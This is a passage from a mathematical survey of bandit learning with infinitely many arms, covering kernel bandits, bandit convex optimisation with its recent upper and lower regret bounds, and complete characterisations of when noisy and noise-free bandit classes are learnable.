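The factor $\sqrt d$ can arise because many directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. There are $K=2T$ unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most $u=\sqrt{4\ln K/d}$ in absolute value. Let these vectors be the arms, let $x^*$ be the best one, and let $\theta=(\varepsilon/u)x^*$, assuming $\varepsilon\le u$. Under the linear model, $x^*$ has a reward of $\varepsilon/u$ and every other arm has a reward within $\varepsilon$ of zero. If the true rewards can differ from the model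 by up to $\varepsilon$, all the other rewards can be exactly zero, so the learner has to try arms one by one until it finds $x^*$. On average it misses $x^*$ in at least three quarters of the rounds and loses $\varepsilon/u$ in each. With 1,000 dimensions and a million rounds, $\varepsilon/u$ is about $4\varepsilon$.

A single-index bandit can be a safer model than a linear bandit because it assumes only that the reward is an unknown function of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. In *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*, Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) study the case where each round offers a new random set of arms drawn from a known density. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ was already known to be possible if the function is monotone. They prove that if the function is only bounded and Lipschitz, the optimal order is $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms, the same exponent as for Lipschitz bandits on an interval.

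Their learner plays random arms for about $d^2T^{2/3}$ rounds. It multiplies each reward by a vector computed from the arms' density, and the average of these weighted vectors points in the direction of $\theta$ for any function with positive average slope. It then projects the arms onto this direction and runs a version of UCB on about $T^{1/3}$ intervals.

### Kernel rewards

The proof for linear rewards uses the number of features only to bound the determinant of $V_t$, which can stay small even with infinitely many features. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is the inner product of the feature vectors of $x$ and $y$. The functions that are linear in these features, with a coefficient vector of finite length, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The length of the coefficient vector is the function's norm, which the learner assumes is at most some $B$.

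GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues introduced in 2010, is the optimistic rule for this setting. GP stands for Gaussian process, a prior under which the rewards of any finite set of arms have a joint normal distribution with covariances $k(x,y)$. After observing rewards $r$ at earlier arms, the learner computes the posterior mean and variance of each arm,

$$m_t(x)=k_t(x)^\top(K_t+I)^{-1}r,\qquad s_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top(K_t+I)^{-1}k_t(x),$$

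where $K_t$ contains the kernel values between earlier arms and $k_t(x)$ those between $x$ and earlier arms. It plays the arm with the highest $m_t(x)+\beta s_t(x)$. With $k(x,y)=\langle x,y\rangle$, this is the linear rule above, and $s_t(x)=\|x\|_t$.

The squared exponential kernel $e^{-|x-y|^2/(2h^2)}$ is a common choice. If $h=0.2$, one observation lowers the variance at a distance of 0.1 by about 39 per cent, but at a distance of 0.6 by less than 0.01 per cent. A single observation therefore gives information that is nearly as local as under a Lipschitz condition. Combining observations gives an advantage over the Lipschitz case because functions in this space are so smooth that their values at a moderate number of points determine them almost completely in between.

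The information gain measures how much $T$ observations can reveal about the function:

$$\gamma_T=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K),$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between the $T$ arms. For the linear kernel it is at most $\tfrac d2\ln(1+T/d)$. For any kernel with $k(x,x)\le1$, replacing $d\ln(1+T/d)$ in the linear proof by $2\gamma_T$ gives a regret bound of

$$4\beta\sqrt{T\gamma_T},\qquad \beta=B+\tfrac12\sqrt{2\gamma_T+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

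Since $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, this bound is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$. Algorithms that work in phases improve it to $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, up to logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors. For risk-sensitive bandits, Dey and colleagues obtain the same rate when the learner evaluates rewards by prospect theory, a model of how people weigh risks, instead of by their mean.

How fast $\gamma_T$ grows depends on the smoothness of the functions in the space. For the squared exponential kernel it is of order $(\ln T)^{d+1}$, so regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. But over a million rounds, $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ is about 190 in one dimension and about 7 million in five, which makes the five-dimensional bound useless.

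Matérn kernels have a parameter $\nu$ that sets the smoothness. Their information gain is of order $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ up to logarithms, which gives regret of order

$$T^{\frac{\nu+d}{2\nu+d}} .$$

For a Matérn kernel in one dimension with $\nu=1$, the exponent is 2/3, as for Lipschitz rewards. With $\nu=5/2$ it is 0.58. The exponent still depends on the dimension, and it approaches 1/2, which gives the rate $\sqrt T$, only as $\nu$ grows and the functions become very smooth.

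If the reward function lies outside the space but within $\varepsilon$ of a function with norm at most $B$, the argument for linear models applies again, and the extra regret is at most $2\varepsilon T(1+2\sqrt{\gamma_T})$. Functions in the squared exponential kernel's space can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded set, but a better approximation may need a much larger $B$, which raises the rest of the bound.

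Jumps are worse because a continuous function cannot approximate them closely. If every customer's limit is 0.80, revenue drops from 0.80 to 0 just above that price, and every continuous function is wrong by at least 0.40 somewhere nearby. An error that large makes the guarantee useless. Setting $B$ too small also invalidates the confidence intervals, even for a function inside the space, and the learner may then stop exploring before it reaches the best region.

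### Gradient descent with full feedback

Convex losses can take too many shapes to be described by a finite list of parameters. But the value and slope of a convex loss at one point still constrain its values far away, because the loss lies on or above each of its tangents. For example, if the slope at $x$ is positive in some direction, moving further in that direction can only increase the loss.

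Online gradient descent uses this fact. Let $S$ be a convex set of diameter $D$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss $\ell_t$ at the learner's point $x_t$. The learner moves to $x_t-\eta g_t$ and, if that lies outside $S$, to the nearest point of $S$. Let $x^*$ be the best fixed point. Convexity bounds the regret in round $t$ by $\langle g_t,x_t-x^*\rangle$, and expanding the square gives

$$|x_{t+1}-x^*|^2\le|x_t-x^*|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,x_t-x^*\rangle+\eta^2|g_t|^2 .$$

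A round with large regret thus brings the learner closer to $x^*$, unless the step is too long. Summing over all rounds gives

$$R_T\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T|g_t|^2 .$$

If gradients have length at most $L$, the best $\eta$ gives $R_T\le DL\sqrt T$, which Zinkevich proved in 2003. This bound does not depend on the dimension, whereas the bound for continuous exponential weights grows with the square root of the dimension, though that method does not need convexity.

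### A gradient from one observation

In *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008) consider a company that decides each week how much to spend on each of $d$ advertising channels and sees only its total profit. Conditions change weekly, so the company cannot measure the gradient by trying two budgets under the same conditions. They show that it can still estimate the gradient from a single random trial.

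In one dimension, the learner tosses a coin to choose between playing $x+r$ and $x-r$. To estimate the slope at $x$, it divides the observed loss by $r$ and reverses the sign if it played $x-r$. For the loss $x^2$ at $x=0.5$ with $r=0.1$, the two possible estimates are 3.6 and $-1.6$. Their average is 1, which is the true slope, though each is far from it. In general the average is $(\ell(x+r)-\ell(x-r))/(2r)$, which is the slope at $x$ of a smoothed loss that averages $\ell$ over the interval from $x-r$ to $x+r$.

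In $d$ dimensions, the learner draws a random direction $u$ of length 1, plays $x+ru$ and uses

$$g=\frac dr\,\ell(x+ru)\,u .$$

By Stokes' theorem, the integral of $\ell$ times the outward unit normal over the surface of a ball of radius $r$ equals the gradient, with respect to the ball's center, of the integral of $\ell$ over the ball. The surface area is $d/r$ times the volume, so the expected value of $g$ is the gradient of the average of $\ell$ over the ball. The loss $\ell$ need not be differentiable.

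*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2024) gives a short proof of a regret bound for losses that lie between 0 and 1 and have Lipschitz constant 1, on a set that contains a ball of radius 1.

1. The estimates have length at most $d/r$, so gradient descent on the smoothed losses has expected regret of at most $Dd\sqrt T/r$.
2. Replacing the losses by smoothed ones and playing $x+ru$ instead of $x$ costs at most $2r$ per round. Staying far enough from the boundary to keep $x+ru$ inside the set costs at most another $r$.
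3. The total is at most $Dd\sqrt T/r+3rT$. With $r=\sqrt{Dd/3}\;T^{-1/4}$ it becomes
$$\mathbb E[R_T]\le2\sqrt{3Dd}\;T^{3/4}.$$

On the five-dimensional unit ball over a million rounds, this bound is about 346,000, compared with 2,000 when the learner sees gradients. The exponent 3/4 is the same in every dimension. It is worse than the exponent for a mesh in one dimension, equal to it in two, and better in three or more. For convex losses that are bounded but not Lipschitz, and so may be very steep near the boundary, Flaxman and colleagues obtain the exponent 5/6.

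Regret grows faster than $\sqrt T$ because the estimates have length $d/r$, so a small $r$ makes them noisy, while a large $r$ blurs the loss. If the learner could evaluate the same loss at both $x+ru$ and $x-ru$, it could use the difference, which shrinks with $r$, and regret would be of order $\sqrt T$ again. Smooth losses also help, because averaging them over a ball of radius $r$ changes them by only order $r^2$. Balancing $\sqrt T/r$ against $r^2T$ then gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

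### From $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt T$

When the convex loss function is fixed and only the noise varies, an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ on an interval, up to logarithms, by discarding parts of the interval. It compares the losses at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the interval. If the loss at three quarters is clearly higher than at one half, convexity implies that the loss is still higher further right, so the algorithm discards the last quarter. If the three points are on average $\Delta$ worse than the best point, about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ rounds are enough to discard a quarter. The algorithm does not work against an adversary, who can later move the best point into a discarded part.

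For adversarial losses, the best general regret bound remained of order $T^{3/4}$ for about a decade. In 2015 Bubeck and colleagues proved that regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, is possible in one dimension, and Bubeck and Eldan soon extended this to every dimension. Both proofs show only that a suitable learner exists. Bubeck, Eldan and Lee (2016), in *Kernel-based methods for bandit convex optimization*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ times a power of $d$, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $T$.

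With linear losses, one observation yields an unbiased estimate of the whole loss function, but no such estimate is known for general convex losses. Bubeck and colleagues therefore estimate a smoothed loss whose smoothing depends on the learner's current distribution $p$. They take a random point $Z$ with the same distribution as $(1-\lambda)Z+\lambda X$, where $X$ is an independent draw from $p$ and $\lambda$ is a small number. The learner plays $Z$ and applies exponential weights to estimates of

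$$\tilde\ell(x)=\mathbb E\,\ell\big((1-\lambda)Z+\lambda x\big).$$

Convexity gives $\tilde\ell(x)\le(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\,\ell(Z)+\lambda\ell(x)$, which rearranges to

$$\mathbb E\,\ell(Z)-\ell(x)\le\frac1\lambda\big(\mathbb E\,\ell(Z)-\tilde\ell(x)\big).$$

By the choice of $Z$, the average of $\tilde\ell$ under $p$ is $\mathbb E\,\ell(Z)$. The right-hand side is therefore $1/\lambda$ times the regret of exponential weights on the smoothed losses. As $p$ concentrates, the smoothing becomes finer where $p$ puts most of its mass, whereas a ball of fixed radius $r$ smooths by the same amount everywhere.

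In more than one dimension, the estimates are reliable only in a "focus region" around the current distribution. The adversary could get the learner to concentrate on a small region and then move the best point elsewhere. The algorithm tests for this and restarts, but only when its regret since the last restart is negative, so restarting does not increase its total regret.

The basic version's regret bound is of order $d^{9.5}\sqrt T(\ln T)^{7.5}$. Even ignoring the logarithms, this is smaller than $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ only when $T$ exceeds $d^{36}$, which is about $7\times10^{10}$ rounds in two dimensions and $10^{25}$ in five. Lattimore considers the algorithm nearly impossible to implement. In 2020 he lowered the power of $d$ to 5/2, but his proof does not provide an algorithm.

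### The remaining gap in the dimension

The best upper bound, from November 2026, is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this regret against an adaptive adversary, assuming only that the losses are convex and bounded.

Their learner draws each point $X$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. From one observed loss $Y$ it estimates both the gradient and the curvature of the smoothed loss:

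$$g=Y\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu),\qquad H=Y\Sigma^{-1}\big((X-\mu)(X-\mu)^\top-\Sigma\big)\Sigma^{-1}.$$

(If $X$ falls outside the set, the learner plays a point inside it and adjusts $Y$.) These estimates define a quadratic approximation to the loss. A Newton step then moves $\mu$ and changes $\Sigma$, so the distribution narrows in directions where the loss curves strongly and stays wide where the loss is flat. Apart from the steps that keep $\mu$ in the focus region, this is continuous exponential weights on the quadratic approximations with their curvature halved. The constants are so large that, in five dimensions, the explicit bound falls below the trivial value $T$ only after more than $10^{43}$ rounds.

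Until 2026 the best lower bound was the one for linear losses, $d\sqrt T$, so it was not known whether convex losses are harder. Rajaraman and Han proved in July 2026 that they are harder once $T$ exceeds about $d^{10/3}$. Every learner then has regret of at least order $d^{4/3}\sqrt T$ on some convex loss function, even if the function never changes and the only difficulty is noise in the observed losses. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro developed the construction and the proof under the authors' guidance.

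The hard losses contain a narrow "tube" at an unknown position. The loss reveals where its minimum is only inside the tube, because outside it the distance from the tube dominates the loss. Suppose the best point is better than an uninformed choice by about $\varepsilon$.

- Locating the tube to within a distance $E$ takes about $d^3/E^2$ rounds, each with regret of order $E$.
- Finding the minimum would take about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds if the learner knew the tube exactly. An error $E$ in its position multiplies this by $(E/\varepsilon)^2$, and each round has regret of order $\varepsilon$.

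The total regret is thus about $d^3/E+d^2E^2/\varepsilon^3$, which is smallest when $E$ is near $\varepsilon d^{1/3}$, where it is of order $d^{8/3}/\varepsilon$. The search takes about $d^{8/3}/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so if it lasts all $T$ rounds, the regret is about $d^{4/3}\sqrt T$.

In shorter games, locating the tube does not improve the order of the regret. Rajaraman and Han show that for $T$ between about $d^2$ and $d^{10/3}$, the minimax regret on the unit ball is of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, so gradient descent with one-point estimates is optimal there up to a constant factor. With 100 dimensions, this range runs from roughly 10,000 to 4.6 million rounds.

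The remaining gap between $d^{4/3}$ and $d^{3/2}$ is a factor of $d^{1/6}$, ignoring logarithms, or about 2.2 in 100 dimensions. Bubeck, Eldan and Lee conjectured in 2016 that $d^{3/2}$ is optimal. They also thought it plausible that $d$ would be enough, but the new lower bound rules that out. Rajaraman and Han also conjecture $d^{3/2}$, but they prove that their family of losses cannot give a lower bound above $d^{4/3}$.

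### When losses are not convex

On a loss with two valleys, gradient descent can settle in the shallower one and incur constant regret per round. Regret guarantees still hold if the total departure from convexity is small. Cheng, Hatano and Takimoto (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Convex Losses*, add perturbations to smooth convex losses. The adversary may choose each perturbation after seeing the learner's action, but the perturbations total at most $C$ over the whole game, whatever the learner plays. Regret is then of order $T^{2/3}+\sqrt C\,T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. For linear losses, earlier work by the same group gives $\sqrt T+\sqrt{CT}$.

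If the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ in every round, then $C=\varepsilon T$ and the linear bound is about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ per round, or 0.1 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The convex bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $T^{-1/3}$, which is 0.01 for a million rounds.

The table compares the three kinds of structure, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| | Linear | Convex | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
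| Assumption | Mean reward is linear in $d$ known features | Every loss is convex and bounded | Mean reward has norm at most $B$ in a known function space |
| Best known rate | $d\sqrt T$, optimal | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$; lower bound $d^{4/3}\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ |
| Effect of dimension | Factor $d$ | Factor between $d^{4/3}$ and $d^{3/2}$ | In the exponent of $T$ (Matérn) or of $\ln T$ (squared exponential) |
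| Computation | Simple updates, but finding the arm with the highest index can be hard | Polynomial time; one-point gradient descent is much cheaper but has rate $T^{3/4}$ | Matrices that grow with $t$, and a search for the highest index |
| When the assumption fails | Error $\varepsilon$ costs up to order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round | Total perturbation $C$ adds $\sqrt C\,T^{2/3}$ for smooth losses; a second valley can cause linear regret | Error $\varepsilon$ costs up to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ per round |

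## Whether a given infinite bandit problem can be learned at all

Lipschitz, linear, convex and kernel bandits each need their own assumptions and proofs. A general theory would determine, for any set of arms and any known class of possible reward functions, whether a learner can succeed. The VC dimension provides such a theory for yes-or-no classification from independent examples. Hanneke and Yang asked in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (2023) whether one exists for bandits.

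Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions from arms to $[0,1]$. The learner is given $\mathcal F$, but not the function $f\in\mathcal F$ that determines the mean rewards. The class is learnable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a number $n$ and a learner that, for every $f\in\mathcal F$, uses at most $n$ pulls to find an arm whose expected mean reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum of $f$. The smallest such $n$ is the query complexity for that $\varepsilon$. Suppose the arms are the positive integers and exactly one is good, but it could be any of them. Trying the arms in order eventually finds the good one, but no fixed number of pulls is enough in every case, so this class is not learnable.

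A class is learnable in this sense exactly when some learner has a single sublinear regret bound that holds for the whole class. If a learner has regret $R(T)$, an arm drawn at random from its $T$ pulls falls short of the supremum by $R(T)/T$ in expectation. For the other direction, the learner runs a search for a near-best arm in the background. In round $t$ it makes the search's next pull with probability $1/\sqrt t$, and otherwise plays the arm the search would currently recommend. The search pulls add at most about $2\sqrt T$ to the regret, and the recommendations keep improving.

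A single learner may not be able to both find the best arm and keep regret low. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs classes with query complexity of order $d$ in which the informative arms have low rewards. Any learner that reliably finds the best arm within $T$ pulls has regret of at least $d/128$ on some function in the class, while a different learner keeps regret below $8\sqrt{2T\ln T}$. When $d$ is large and $T$ is of order $d$, the first bound exceeds the second, so no learner can reliably find the best arm and also keep regret that low.

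### A class that the standard axioms do not settle

Hanneke and Yang found a class of reward functions on the real line whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, assuming ZFC is consistent. The rewards have no noise, so a pull reveals the exact value of $f$.

The proof starts from a problem called "estimating the maximum". A learner sees $n$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $P$ that puts all its probability on countably many real numbers. The learner must then name a finite set of numbers whose total probability under $P$ is close to 1. The numbers it has seen may not be enough. If $P$ is uniform on a billion points, 1,000 draws cover at most a millionth of the probability, so the learner also has to guess numbers it has not seen.

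This would be easy with positive integers, because the learner could name every integer up to the largest one drawn. The next draw exceeds all $n$ earlier ones with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, so after 99 draws the named set has an expected probability of at least 0.99.

The real numbers cannot be listed in this way. The continuum hypothesis, which ZFC neither proves nor disproves, states that no set is larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. The learner takes the draw that comes last in this ordering and lists its predecessors. It then names that draw and every number on the list up to the draw that appears furthest down. A further draw falls outside this set only if, of all $n+1$ draws, it comes last in the ordering or last in the list, which has probability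 at most $2/(n+1)$.

Each additional size of infinity between that of the integers and that of the real numbers requires one more step of this kind. Ben-David, Hrubeš and co-authors proved in 2019 that no learner succeeds if there are infinitely many such sizes.

Hanneke and Yang turn this into a bandit problem with two kinds of arms.

1. Every finite set $h$ of numbers has an arm that pays $(2+P(h))/3$. Finding a near-best arm therefore means finding a set with probability close to 1.
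2. A sequence of further arms pays at most $1/3$, and their rewards are themselves numbers from the support of $P$. Pulling these arms at random simulates draws from $P$. Another sequence of arms tells the learner how many of the first sequence it must choose from for the simulation to be accurate.

A method for estimating the maximum thus gives a bandit learner. The converse is harder to prove because a bandit learner can also pull the arm for a set $h$ and observe $P(h)$, which it can't determine from draws alone. This helps only if $h$ contains a number the learner has not yet seen that has positive probability. A learner that can find such sets can guess unseen numbers, and Hanneke and Yang use this ability to build a method for estimating the maximum.

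The result shows that ZFC cannot provide a test that gives the right answer for every noise-free class. The guarantees for Lipschitz or linear rewards are unaffected, because they have ordinary proofs. The obstacle is not computational, since the question is whether any learning rule exists, even an uncomputable one. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) contrasts such results with the halting problem for this reason. The rule above depends on an ordering of the real numbers that nobody could use in practice, and the theorem requires a definition of learning that permits such rules.

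When rewards are noise-free and always 0 or 1, there is a simple test for whether a class of reward functions is learnable. Let $\sigma$ be the supremum of the numbers $s$ for which some single distribution over arms has probability at least $s$ of drawing an arm with reward 1, for every function in the class that is not zero everywhere. The class is learnable exactly when $\sigma>0$, and the query complexity is between about $(1-\varepsilon)/\sigma$ and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\sigma$.

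Randomisation can be essential here too. Suppose every arm in $[0,1]$ has reward 1, except for finitely many with reward 0. A uniform draw finds an arm with reward 1 with probability 1, but for any deterministic learner, some reward function of this kind gives 0 at every arm the learner tries.

### The answer when rewards are noisy

Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, extend this test to all classes of mean rewards, provided that the rewards may have any distribution on $[0,1]$ with the right mean. They define the generalised maximin volume

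$$\gamma_\alpha=\sup_p\ \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb P_{a\sim p}\Big(\sup_b f(b)-f(a)\le\alpha\Big),$$

where $p$ ranges over all distributions on the arms. If $\gamma_\alpha$ is positive, a single distribution, chosen before any reward arrives, has at least some fixed chance of hitting an arm within $\alpha$ of the best, whichever function is true. The class is learnable exactly when $\gamma_\alpha>0$ for every $\alpha>0$.

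To see that this is sufficient, let $p$ attain $\gamma=\gamma_{\alpha/2}$.

1. The learner draws $m=\frac1\gamma\ln\frac2\delta$ arms from $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, one of them is within $\alpha/2$ of the best.
2. It pulls each of these arms $\frac{8}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}$ times. By Hoeffding's inequality, all averages are within $\alpha/4$ of their means with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.
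3. The arm with the highest average is then within $\alpha$ of the best.

For the converse, suppose a learner succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $T$ pulls. Now suppose we answer every pull with a fair coin flip of 0 or 1 instead of its true reward. The learner's final choice then has a distribution $p$ that does not depend on $f$. If the true rewards are also 0 or 1, each flip matches the true reward with probability $1/2$, so all $T$ match with probability $2^{-T}$. When they all match, the learner behaves as if it had received the true rewards. Its choice is therefore near-best with probability at least $(1-\delta)2^{-T}$ for every $f$, and $\gamma_\alpha$ is at least this large.

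The table gives $\gamma_\alpha$ for $\alpha=0.1$.

| Class of mean rewards | $\gamma_{0.1}$ |
|---|---|
| All functions on $K$ arms | $1/K$ |
| All revenue curves for prices in $[0,1]$ | at least 0.1 |
| Linear functions with $\lvert\theta\rvert=1$ on the unit disc | about 0.14 |
| The same in 20 dimensions | about $1.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| One good arm among infinitely many | 0 |

For $K$ arms, the uniform distribution is best. For the seller, prices up to 0.1 below the best one are near-best, so a uniformly random price is near-best with probability at least 0.1, even if demand jumps. With linear rewards on the disc, the good directions lie within about 26 degrees of $\theta$ and make up 14 per cent of the circle. In $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_\alpha$ is at least of order $\alpha^d$, so it is always positive. If only one arm is good, every distribution gives some arms arbitrarily little probability,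 and any of these may be the good one.

### Why noise simplifies the question

Without noise, a single reward can contain unlimited information. In an example from Brukhim and colleagues, the arms are $0,1,2,\dots$, one arm $i\ge1$ pays 1, arm 0 pays $1/(2i)$, and all others pay 0. One pull of arm 0 identifies the best arm. With Gaussian noise of any positive variance, no fixed number of pulls is enough for every $i$, because the values $1/(2i)$ become too close together to tell apart as $i$ grows. A binary reward carries at most one bit, so $T$ pulls have at most $2^T$ possible outcomes, and the coin-flip argument uses this limit.

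The class whose noise-free learnability is independent of ZFC also encodes information in exact rewards. With arbitrary noise, ZFC is enough to prove that the class is not learnable. Near-best arms correspond to finite sets of numbers, and for any distribution over arms and any $c>0$, only finitely many numbers belong to the drawn arm's set with probability above $c$. Let $P$ put all its probability on one of the other numbers. For $\alpha<1/3$, only arms whose sets contain that number are near-best, so an arm drawn from the distribution is near-best with probability at most $c$. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily small, $\gamma_\alpha=0$.

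Hanneke and Wang prove that the same criterion applies if all rewards are binary, if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, or if rewards are unbounded with a known variance.

Low noise can greatly reduce the number of pulls needed. Brukhim and colleagues study $K$ ordinary arms, one of which pays 1 while the others pay $1/2$, plus an informative arm that pays $i/(4K)$ when arm $i$ is best. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, finding the best arm takes on the order of $K^{2/3}$ pulls, up to logarithmic factors, or about 100 for 1,000 arms. The learner pulls the informative arm until about $K^{2/3}$ candidates remain, then tests those. If the noise variance is well below $K^{-2/3}$, a single pull identifies the best arm with probability at least 3/4.

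### An exponential range of query complexities

For fixed $\alpha$ and $\delta$, the two proofs place the query complexity between order $\ln(1/\gamma)$ and order $1/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Wang show that every rate in this range occurs.

Their examples use a binary tree of arms. Along the path to the best arm, each node has mean reward $1/3$ if the path continues left and $2/3$ if it continues right. Nodes off the path give a reward of 0. Each leaf holds a bucket of arms. The best arm is in one of these buckets and gives a reward of 1, while all the other arms in the buckets give 0. With 20 levels and one arm per bucket, there are about a million possible best arms. A learner can follow the path with about 96 pulls per level, or 1,920 in total, and fail with probability at most 10 per cent. If all million arms are in a single bucket, the learner has to search them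 one by one. In both cases, $\gamma$ is about one in a million.

The fast search works only because the learner chooses each pull based on earlier rewards. If it has to fix all its pulls in advance, it needs on the order of $1/\gamma$ pulls, even when each bucket holds one arm.

The criterion therefore shows whether a class is learnable, but gives only a rough idea of how hard it is to learn. For the linear class in 20 dimensions, $1/\gamma_{0.1}$ is about 70 million and $\log_2(1/\gamma_{0.1})$ is about 26, while the optimal number of pulls is of order $d^2/\alpha^2=40{,}000$.

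### When an adversary chooses the functions

When an adversary can choose a different function from $\mathcal F$ in every round, the best fixed arm depends on the average of the chosen functions, which may lie outside $\mathcal F$. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, prove that sublinear regret is possible exactly when the convex hull of $\mathcal F$, the set of all finite weighted averages of its functions, has $\gamma_\alpha>0$ at every scale $\alpha$. The condition is the same for oblivious and adaptive adversaries.

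The two criteria can give different answers. Let $\mathcal F$ contain every function on $[0,1]$ that equals 1 on half of the interval, by length, and 0 on the other half. If the function stays fixed, ten random arms include a good one with probability above 0.999. An adversary can instead choose two functions that both equal 1 at one secret point but differ everywhere else, and toss a coin each round to decide which to use. Every other arm then has an average reward of $1/2$, so the learner again faces one good arm hidden among uncountably many. For the seller, the two criteria give the same answer, because an average of revenue curves is also a revenue curve.

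Against an oblivious adversary, the learner can draw enough arms beforehand and run a version of EXP3 on them. An adaptive adversary could recognise these arms and give them low rewards, so the learner instead runs EXP3 on a finite collection of distributions and draws a new arm from the chosen distribution every round. The proof shows that a suitable collection exists, but its bound on the collection's size is enormous, about $e^{2400}$ if the relevant volume is 0.1 and each distribution may miss the near-best arms with probability 0.1.

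Both criteria simplify when the set of arms is countable. Any distribution on such a set puts all but an arbitrarily small part of its probability on finitely many arms. If it hits a near-best arm with probability at least $\gamma$ for every function, some finite list of arms must contain a near-best one for every function. A noisy bandit problem with countably many arms is therefore learnable only if such a finite list exists at each accuracy. On uncountable sets, a problem can be learnable without one, as in the earlier class where all but finitely many arms in $[0,1]$ pay 1.

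### No dimension that finitely many points can verify

The VC and Littlestone dimensions have finite character, which means that finitely many inputs and functions are enough to prove that the dimension is at least $d$. Brukhim and colleagues show that no dimension with this property can characterise noise-free bandit learning.

Suppose a class has dimension at least $d$, and finitely many arms are enough to prove it. We can change the reward of one other arm in every function so that its new value encodes that function's best arm. The original proof still applies because the rewards of the arms it uses are unchanged, so the dimension is still at least $d$. But two pulls are now enough to find the best arm. Pulling the altered arm reveals which arm is encoded, and pulling that arm shows which of the two has the higher reward.

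The argument works even for finite classes, but it requires at least as many possible reward values as arms, so it does not cover binary rewards. The result about ZFC, by contrast, does not by itself rule out such a dimension because, as Ben-David and colleagues explain, changing the model of set theory can change the set of arms or the class, and therefore the dimension.

### Two pulls, but too much computation

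Query complexity does not measure the computation a learner must do between pulls. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class for each $n$ in which two pulls identify the best arm, but no learner can find it in time polynomial in $n$ unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time randomised algorithms can solve when they may err only on "yes" instances. If RP equalled NP, such algorithms would exist for many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

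The class has $2^{n+1}+1$ arms.

1. The reward of a special arm encodes a logical formula with $n$ variables.
2. Another $2^n$ arms represent the possible assignments of true and false to these variables. The first assignment that satisfies the formula may have a small reward that names an arm in the third group.
3. The remaining $2^n$ arms pay 0, except that the named one pays 1.

The class also contains functions in which only the special arm gives any reward, so it is the best arm. With unlimited computing time, the learner can pull the special arm, find the first satisfying assignment by brute force, and pull the corresponding arm. If the reward from that arm is positive, it identifies the best arm. Otherwise, the special arm is best.

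A fast learner could be used to test satisfiability quickly. The test simulates the learner, returning the formula as the first arm's reward and zero for every other arm, until the learner tries a satisfying assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, the learner probably has to try such an assignment, because otherwise it has only a negligible chance of guessing the best of $2^n$ arms in polynomially many pulls.

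For this class, fast algorithms can solve standard subproblems: finding a function consistent with past rewards, predicting rewards with bounded total squared error, and finding the best arm of a function from its description. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing which arms to pull.

### Eluder dimension and decision-estimation coefficient

The eluder dimension, which appeared earlier in the regret bound for linear rewards, measures how long a sequence of arms can be when no arm's reward can be predicted from the rewards of the arms before it. It gives useful upper bounds for many classes, but it has finite character, so it cannot characterise noise-free learnability. When rewards are noisy, it can also be far larger than the number of pulls needed. In the tree with a million possible best arms, a learner that tries the bottom arms one by one learns almost nothing about the rest from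 each failure, so the dimension is about a million, even though a learner that follows the path needs only 1,920 pulls.

The decision-estimation coefficient, introduced by Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin in 2021, compares the cost of a pull with the information it provides. A model $M$ assigns each arm $a$ a reward distribution $M(a)$ with mean $f^M(a)$. Given a current estimate $\bar M$ and a constant $c>0$, the coefficient is

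$$\inf_p\ \sup_{M}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\Big[\sup_b f^M(b)-f^M(a)-c\,D^2\big(M(a),\bar M(a)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between distributions. A small value means that the learner can choose arms so that, whichever model is true, it either loses little or receives rewards that reveal an error in its estimate.

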